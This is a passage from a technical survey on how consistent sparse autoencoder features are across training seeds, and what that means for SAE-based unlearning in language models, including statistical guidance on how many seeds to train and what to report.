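Bagging did worst for every pair. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the ensemble held more than 20 similar gender features, so some remained. The same could happen in unlearning. If eight SAEs each have a feature for infection, these copies could fill eight of the 20 places on the list, and clamping the listed features would cover fewer subjects. All the scores are low, and Chanin found SCR unreliable, so this is only suggestive. But it is the closest evidence on how an ensemble would affect unlearning, and it favours boosting, whose later SAEs are less likely to repeat earlier features. Either kind of ensemble requires training eight SAEs.

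Gerasimov and colleagues avoid the duplicates by going through the features of several SAEs in turn and adding a feature to a pool only if its similarity to every feature already in it is below 0.7. They then estimate how often each pooled feature reappears across the source SAEs, use the 16,384 most frequent to initialise a new SAE, and train it for about 2 million more tokens.

On GPT-2, a modest number of source SAEs was enough to fill the new dictionary mostly with stable features, and the dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The brief extra training made some features less reproducible again, which suggests that directions specific to one seed can still help reconstruction. On SAEBench, the pooled SAE did slightly better than a standard one at sparse probing (0.673 against 0.656) and slightly worse on the two tests that suppress features (0.258 against 0.269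 on SCR, and 0.090 against 0.107 on TPP). The comparison doesn't include the unlearning test.

Of these methods, pooling looks the most promising for unlearning, because it increases stability without shrinking the dictionary or filling it with copies. It is again weak on rare subjects. In one pooled dictionary, every selected feature had a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3 before the final training, so a virology feature that only one SAE in five learns would have been left out.

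### Restricting what an SAE can learn

The remaining methods try to leave a single SAE with fewer equally good solutions. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extend the Matryoshka design so that every feature has its own place in an order. Their loss averages the reconstruction error over many cut-off points ℓ, using only the first ℓ features each time:

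L = Σ p(ℓ) ‖h − (z₁d₁ + … + z_ℓ d_ℓ)‖²

Here p(ℓ) is the probability of choosing cut-off ℓ. Early features contribute to almost every term, so the SAE does best when the most useful features come first. This leaves less room for features to be arranged or mixed differently across seeds.

On Gemma-2-2B, the early features of the ordered SAEs agreed more across seeds than those of a Matryoshka SAE with randomly chosen group sizes. This advantage disappeared between the first 1,024 and 2,048 of the 4,096 features, and over the whole dictionary the ordered SAEs agreed less than the Matryoshka ones. They also took more compute to train and reconstructed slightly less well. This is a poor trade-off for unlearning, because specialised biology features would probably come late in the order, where stability is lowest.

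*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana et al., 2025) instead requires each decoder vector to be a weighted average of real activations, plus a small correction. To keep this manageable, it first summarises the activations as 32,000 cluster centres. On the image model DINOv2, the average similarity between matched features was 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK SAEs, with almost the same explained variance (89.3% and 89.5%).

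This is the largest gain of any method here, but some of it could come from a shared starting point. In the published pseudocode, each decoder vector starts exactly at a cluster centre. If the runs used the same centres in the same order, their decoders started identical, whatever the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on language model activations and could not get competitive reconstruction, so an unlearning test would first need a version that works on text.

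*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) introduces group bias adaptation, which controls how often features fire. The method divides the features into ten groups with target firing rates from 10% to 0.1% of tokens. Every 50 training steps, it lowers the bias of any feature that fires more often than its target and raises the bias of any that almost never fires. Training adjusts the other weights only to reduce the reconstruction error. Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version recovers all the true features if the data follow their statistical model.

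They tested consistency with three seeds on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The method beat TopK, but SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent in three of the four comparisons, although they reconstructed the activations less well. The comparisons covered only the 0.3% or 0.05% of features (about 200 or 33 of 66,000) with the highest peak activations, or with peaks that stood out most from their usual values. They therefore provide little evidence about the features that an unlearning procedure would choose.

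Controlling firing rates could still help with unlearning, because the selection step discards features that fire too often on the retain set. If a feature had the same upper limit on its firing rate under every seed, it might fall on the same side of that cutoff more often. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, and the feature for a given concept could end up in a different group under another seed.

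### Should SAEs be consistent?

These methods reflect a disagreement about what SAEs are for. Song and colleagues argue that the field should treat consistency as an essential criterion and report it routinely. One reason is that labelling thousands of features takes a lot of work, and researchers could reuse the labels for a new SAE if its features matched the old ones. Another is that consistency can help outsiders judge whether to trust the features a company publishes from an SAE trained on private data. They can't check the features against that data, but they can at least ask whether the same features appeared in several runs.

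Consistency can also help in choosing an SAE's settings. Reconstruction keeps improving as k grows, so it can't show when k is too large. In the synthetic experiments of Song and colleagues, agreement between seeds and agreement with the true features both fell when k was too small or too large.

The opposing view is that an SAE can be a useful tool without its decomposition being unique. Song and colleagues reply that even a pragmatic decomposition is more useful if its features are stable. They accept that features from a single run are good enough for exploration but say claims about causes or safety need a defined and measured level of stability.

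Both sides are partly right about unlearning, because a claim about which feature carries the knowledge needs consistent features, while removing the knowledge needs only a consistent score. The results above give little reason to assume that more consistent features improve edits. Weight regularisation improved steering, but bagging made gender bias harder to remove. Consistency is therefore worth reporting, but it is not enough on its own to select an SAE for unlearning.

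### Features that are consistently wrong

Agreement between seeds also doesn't guarantee that the features are correct. Wang and colleagues show this with artificial data built from 100 known features in 80 dimensions. Ordinary TopK SAEs trained with ten different seeds had an average similarity of 0.572 to each other but only 0.479 to the true features. If their errors were independent, we would expect the SAEs to be no more similar to each other than to the true features, so they must have shared some errors.

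Ordered SAEs did much better on the same data, with a similarity of 0.664 to each other and 0.814 to the true features. But in a second synthetic test, which followed the design of Song and colleagues, they were only about as consistent as the other SAE types, so ordering does not always prevent shared mistakes.

Shared mistakes can arise because every seed minimises the same loss on the same data. Suppose the model represents virology and ordinary medicine as two perpendicular directions, v and m, but the training text nearly always mentions them together and to the same degree. Sparsity then favours a single feature for both:

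d = 0.71 v + 0.71 m

Using d instead of two separate features leaves room for one more feature on the token, so every seed may learn d. Its similarity across seeds would then be 1, but its similarity to the true virology direction would be 0.71, which still passes the usual threshold for a match.

Clamping this feature to −100 would push the activation by about −71 along both virology and medicine. The unlearning score and the damage to the model's medical knowledge might both be high and almost identical for every seed. Training more SAEs would only reproduce that damage. The experimenter would have to test the edited model on ordinary medical questions to notice it, and the four MMLU subjects that Farrell and colleagues used barely cover these.

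## How many seeds to run and what to report

An experimenter has to train several SAEs to estimate what a newly trained one would achieve. How many to train, and how many times to evaluate each, depends on how much unlearning scores vary between SAEs and between evaluations of the same SAE. No published study appears to have measured either kind of variation for SAE unlearning in language models, so any calculation has to start from assumed values.

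### Two sources of error

Suppose an experimenter trains S SAEs that differ only in their training seed, evaluates each one E times with different evaluation seeds, and averages all the scores. The variance of that average is

Var(mean) = σ²_train / S + σ²_eval / (S · E)

Here σ_train is the standard deviation of the SAEs' true scores across training seeds, and σ_eval is the standard deviation of repeated evaluations of one SAE. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* derives the same formula for unlearning without SAEs, where the training seed is the one used to train the model before unlearning.

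More evaluations shrink only the second term. If σ_train is 0.04 and σ_eval is 0.02, the standard error of the mean works out as follows:

| SAEs trained | Evaluations of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.014 |

Two SAEs evaluated once each give a better estimate of the average SAE's score than one SAE evaluated a thousand times. Repeated evaluation can also make the estimate look much more precise than it is. From ten evaluations of one SAE, the experimenter would calculate a standard error of 0.02/√10, or 0.006, when the real error is 0.040.

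With a deterministic test such as SAEBench, the calculated error would be zero. In a similar case, the multiple-seeds study applied a deterministic unlearning method to 75 image classifiers that differed only in their seed. Repeated runs on the same classifier always gave the same result, but accuracy on the forgotten class had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points across classifiers.

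The formula also assumes the evaluation errors are independent. If every SAE is tested on the same questions, an unusually easy set affects all the scores alike, and training more SAEs doesn't average this out. Only about 520 biology questions pass the all-orders filter on gemma-2-2b-it, so some of this shared error is unavoidable.

When training is expensive, a few evaluations per SAE are worthwhile. For a fixed compute budget, the best number is approximately

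E* = (σ_eval / σ_train) · √(c_train / c_eval)

where c_train and c_eval are the costs of training and evaluating one SAE. Chanin needed about three hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics card, to train each SAE on 300 million tokens. An unlearning test takes about ten minutes on a consumer card. If we count an hour on either card as equal, the cost ratio is 18, and the standard deviations above give an E* of 2.1. Two or three evaluations of each SAE would be enough, and the rest of the budget should go to training more SAEs.

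Each new training run can also vary several sources of randomness at once. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that varying more sources brought a limited estimate closer to the ideal one with 51 times less compute. For SAE unlearning, this means giving each run new starting weights, a new data order and new selection texts.

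The drawback is that the experimenter can't tell which change caused the spread. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) tested two stages separately. It retrained the dictionary with five seeds, then kept one dictionary fixed and retrained the component that selects concepts for each patient, again with five seeds. With the dictionary fixed, the selector ranked concepts similarly across seeds (average rank correlation 0.87). An unlearning experiment could likewise keep one SAE fixed and repeat only the feature selection.

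### From a spread to a number of seeds

If s is the standard deviation of the SAEs' scores in the experiment, the 95% confidence interval for their true mean extends this far on either side of the average:

half-width = t · s / √S

The multiplier t comes from the t-distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom. It is larger for small samples because s is uncertain. The half-width is 2.48 s for three seeds, 1.24 s for five and 0.72 s for ten. With an s of 0.045, three seeds would locate the mean only to within ±0.11, a margin larger than many of the unlearning scores on SAEBench. Five seeds would narrow this to ±0.06 and ten to ±0.03.

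Comparing two methods takes more seeds, because both averages are uncertain. An experimenter needs about 17 SAEs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation of the scores, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. Detecting a difference of two standard deviations takes about 6 per method, and half a standard deviation takes about 64.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, also arrive at 17 runs, but for a slightly smaller difference of 0.9 standard deviations, because they use a one-sided test. They warn against trusting a standard deviation from a small pilot. If five pilot runs underestimated it by 40%, the same calculation would give 7 runs instead of 17. They advise at least 20 pilot runs, which few SAE researchers could afford, so in practice it is safer to train more SAEs than the calculation gives.

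A paired comparison, in which two edits use the same SAEs, can take fewer SAEs because the experimenter can analyse the difference between the edits' scores on each SAE. About ten SAEs are enough to detect an average difference as large as the standard deviation of those differences.

### What other fields learned

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, have had a similar debate about seeds. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues used the same algorithm ten times to train a simulated robot to run, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant (t-test, p = 0.0016). Henderson and colleagues also criticised papers for reporting only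 the best few of many runs.

Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one split with a large difference doesn't show how often such differences arise by chance. Colas and colleagues estimated the rate by repeatedly drawing two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, found a false difference slightly more than 5% of the time, the intended rate. A bootstrap test, which resamples the observed scores, found one about 10% of the time. Five seeds and a suitable test therefore give reasonable protection against false discoveries, but they will miss many real differences.

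In *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, Reimers and Gurevych (2017) reran two systems that find names in text. Their published scores were 91.21% and 90.94%, and the first system's paper had reported the difference as significant. Over 86 runs with different seeds, the first system had a median of 90.64% and never exceeded 91.00%. The second had a higher median, 90.81% over 41 runs, which reversed the published ranking.

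The gap between those medians is about 0.8 standard deviations, so detecting it reliably would take about 25 runs of each system. Choosing the run that scored best on separate development data didn't solve the problem either. For the second system, that run reached 90.31% on the test data, while the runner-up reached 91.00%.

The same lessons apply to a paper that recommends an SAE unlearning method for new models, but not to one that only describes an edit made with a released SAE.

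### A worked example

Suppose a lab compares two SAE types, A and B. It trains five SAEs of each type and evaluates each one twice, with new selection texts but the same test questions each time. It has decided in advance that an edit may lose at most two of 300 MMLU answers. All the numbers are invented.

| Training seed | A: two scores | A: mean | A: most MMLU answers lost | B: two scores | B: mean | B: most MMLU answers lost |
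|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31, 0.35 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.20, 0.16 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.25, 0.23 | 0.24 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.36, 0.38 | 0.37 | 6 | 0.23, 0.25 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.27, 0.25 | 0.26 | 2 | 0.18, 0.22 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.31 | 2 | 0.28, 0.30 | 0.29 | 2 |

The laboratory would have reported that A led by 0.15 if it had run only the first seed, and that B led by 0.01 if it had run only the second.

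The analysis uses one mean per SAE, because two evaluations of the same SAE are not independent evidence about its type. A averages 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.056, and B averages 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.042. The difference is 0.07, and its standard error is

√(0.056²/5 + 0.042²/5) ≈ 0.031

Welch's test has about 7.5 degrees of freedom here, which gives a multiplier of 2.33. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.07 ± 0.073, or −0.003 to 0.143. A did better on average, but the interval includes zero, so this result doesn't establish that A is better.

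More evaluations of these ten SAEs would hardly help. The paired scores imply a σ_eval of about 0.02 and a σ_train of about 0.048, so even unlimited evaluations would reduce the standard error only from 0.031 to 0.030. If the true difference is 0.07 and the standard deviations are right, the laboratory needs about nine SAEs of each type for 80% power. If the standard deviation estimated from five seeds is 40% too low, it needs about 23 of each type.

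A's highest-scoring SAE lost six MMLU answers, which broke the side-effect limit. The laboratory shouldn't drop that SAE, because a future user could get one like it. It should report that four of A's five SAEs and all five of B's met the limit, and that type A probably removes more knowledge but may do so less safely. It should then choose a new number of seeds and test the difference again on new SAEs. Adding one SAE at a time until the test becomes significant would raise the false-positive rate.

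### A replication protocol

A replication that supports a claim about future SAEs could follow these steps:

1. Write down the number of seeds, the unlearning score, the limit on side effects and the planned comparison before training the SAEs.
2. Divide the questions into a tuning set and a test set, and choose the retain threshold, number of features and clamp strength on the tuning set only.
3. Train the planned number of SAEs for each method, with new starting weights and a new data order each time.
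4. Rerun feature selection from the beginning for every SAE.
5. Give each SAE of a method its own evaluation seeds, and use the same list of evaluation seeds for every method.
6. Run the control edits on every SAE.
7. Publish each SAE's score, side effects and selected features, including those of failed runs.

*PhysSAE* shows how to do the first step. It put its predictions, thresholds and scoring rules into the analysis code and stored a timestamped fingerprint of that code before training any of the networks reserved for confirmation.

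The second step departs from common practice. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes another SAE design, follows SAEBench in choosing the best setting and scoring it on the same questions. If people using the method would choose new settings for each SAE, the replication should do so too, but on the tuning questions.

In the fourth step, the main result should come from selecting features afresh in each SAE, because someone who trains a new SAE will usually have no earlier list to copy. Taking the features from the first SAE and finding their closest matches in the others tests whether an edit transfers between SAEs.

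The shared list in the fifth step makes comparisons between two methods fairer, because their corresponding SAEs are evaluated with the same selection texts and questions. Within a method, using different evaluation seeds keeps the errors as independent as the supply of texts and questions allows.

### Controls and side effects

Two controls help explain a score. The first clamps random features that fire about as often as the selected ones. If this removes as much knowledge as clamping the selected features, the selection procedure isn't contributing much. The second, the random-decoder control of Farrell and colleagues, edits the same tokens but changes the direction of the edit.

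The third control runs the SAE without clamping any features. Zehavi and colleagues found that replacing the model's activations with the SAE's full reconstruction damaged the knowledge they wanted to keep, even before they removed any features. They avoided this by subtracting the selected features from the original activations. If an experiment uses the full reconstruction, a seed whose SAE reconstructs biology texts badly could seem good at unlearning.

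Experimenters should run these controls on every SAE, because the control results may also depend on the seed. If random features reached an unlearning score of 0.25 on one SAE, a score of 0.30 on that SAE would mean little.

Averaging unlearning and retention scores can hide differences between seeds. *SAEmnesia* (2025) uses an SAE to remove concepts from an image generator. Over four seeds, the standard deviation was 2.6 percentage points for unlearning accuracy, 1.3 and 0.5 for two measures of what the generator retained, and only 0.4 for the average of all three. If the three measures varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 1.0, so seeds that unlearned more probably tended to retain less. Reporting unlearning and retention separately for each seed lets readers see such trade-offs.

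### Reporting overlap beside the score

The score and the features can each be stable without the other, so a replication should report both. If the score barely changes across seeds but few of the clamped features have counterparts in other runs, the method may be useful, but its effect can't be attributed to any single feature. If most clamped features reappear but the score still varies, the cause may be a few firing thresholds or one harmful feature on the list. The experimenter can look for the cause by comparing the lists from different seeds.

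Overlap among the clamped features is more informative than overlap across the whole dictionary. For both, Jedryszek and Crook offer three convenient measures: the average similarity of each feature to its best match, the share of features with a match above 0.7, and the share that passes the strict encoder-and-decoder rule. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* adds that comparisons between pairs of seeds are not independent. Five SAEs form ten pairs, but each SAE appears in four of them, so an error bar that treats the pairs as ten independent measurements will usually be too narrow.

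The list of features can also change without any retraining. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues studied scores for automatic explanations of SAE features in two language models. One of these scores measures how well an explanation predicts which texts activate the feature. In Pythia-160M, its average stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on four text collections. But when they redrew the example texts from the same collection, the ten best-scoring features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. Two of the other three scores had the same problem.

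An experimenter who picks features by the quality of their explanations could therefore get a different list from the same SAE. The usual unlearning procedure ranks features by how often they fire. That ranking should be steadier over a million tokens of text, which is easy to check by repeating the selection with new texts.

### Evidence for a single feature

The number of seeds for a claim about one feature follows from a simple calculation. If a feature has probability p of reappearing in a new SAE, the chance that it reappears in all of n others is pⁿ. The lowest value of p that the data don't rule out at 95% confidence is therefore

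p_low = 0.05^(1/n)

| Other SAEs, all with a match | Reappearance probability is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 29 | 0.90 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

A feature that reappears in five out of five other SAEs may still be missing from almost half of all SAEs. Showing that a feature's probability of reappearing in another SAE exceeds 0.95 takes 59 matches out of 59, or 92 out of 93 if there is one miss. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it has a match in at least 91 of 95 other SAEs, but just reaching that cutoff shows only that the probability is above about 0.91. Their estimates for whole groups of features are more precise because they average over thousands of features.

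The experimenter also has to choose the feature before looking for matches. Among 100 features that each reappear half the time, about three will have a match in every one of five other SAEs by luck.

A claim that the feature carries knowledge also depends on the results of clamping its counterparts in the other SAEs, and the same table applies to those results. If clamping works in five out of five SAEs, the probability that it would work in another is above 0.55.

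### What each kind of claim requires

| Claim | Training seeds | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|---|
| One particular SAE removes the knowledge | 1 | The edit works on new questions and stays within the limit on side effects |
| The method works in general | At least 5, preferably 10 | The average score clearly exceeds that of the controls |
| One SAE type beats another | About 6 per type for a gap of two standard deviations, 17 for one | The interval for the difference excludes zero |
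| A feature carries the knowledge | 1 original and 59 others for a probability above 0.95 | Every other SAE has a counterpart, and clamping it removes the same answers |

One seed is enough for the first claim even if the SAE was the best of many. A company could train ten SAEs and use only the best one. It would need to test that SAE on new questions, because its score on the questions used to choose it probably includes some luck, as the development scores of Reimers and Gurevych illustrate. The company could then say how well its own system works, though not how well another laboratory's first attempt would work.

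Five seeds are a compromise for the claim about the method in general, because they are enough for a usable estimate of the average but too few to learn much about rare failures. If a regulator wanted 95% confidence that at least 90% of new SAEs would pass a test, 29 out of 29 would have to pass it. It would usually take less work to test every SAE before use, which would require only the first kind of claim.

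The seed counts for comparing SAE types assume that the gap between the types' scores is about as large as the spread across seeds. If one type scores 0.05 with every seed and another scores 0.40, three seeds of each are enough to tell them apart. The gaps between Chanin's variants of one SAE design are so small relative to the spread that even 17 seeds might not separate them.

### Cost and cheaper substitutes

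These requirements take a lot of compute but are feasible for small models. At three H100-hours per SAE, a comparison with six seeds per type takes 36 hours, the same as Chanin's 12 training runs. With 17 seeds per type it takes 102 hours, and testing a single feature with 60 SAEs takes 180. Chanin's longer runs, on 1.5 billion tokens, took 12 hours each, and runs of that length would quadruple these figures. Larger language models would need still more compute.

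Running the language model to produce activations takes a large part of the compute, so an experimenter can save compute by training several SAEs at once on the same activations. These SAEs would have different starting weights but the same data order, so their scores would probably vary less than scores from fully independent runs.

Smaller SAEs are a less dependable substitute. Changing the width can raise or lower feature stability, depending on the model and layer, and a small SAE may unlearn too little to be informative, as happened with the narrow ReLU SAEs of Ghosh and colleagues. A pilot with small SAEs is useful only if they score well above the controls, and its standard deviation is at best a rough estimate of the standard deviation for larger SAEs.

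Shorter training has a similar weakness. Ghosh and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders reach good reconstruction well before they learn their final features, so short runs could make the features look less reproducible than they would be after full training. Single-run predictors of stability need even less compute, but they estimate which features will reappear and don't provide an unlearning score.

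The best use of a small budget is probably to train three to five full-size SAEs at one early layer, where unlearning is strong enough to measure, instead of one SAE at each of several layers. If that is too expensive, an experimenter can publish a result from one SAE, as long as the title and abstract make a claim about that SAE and not about the method.
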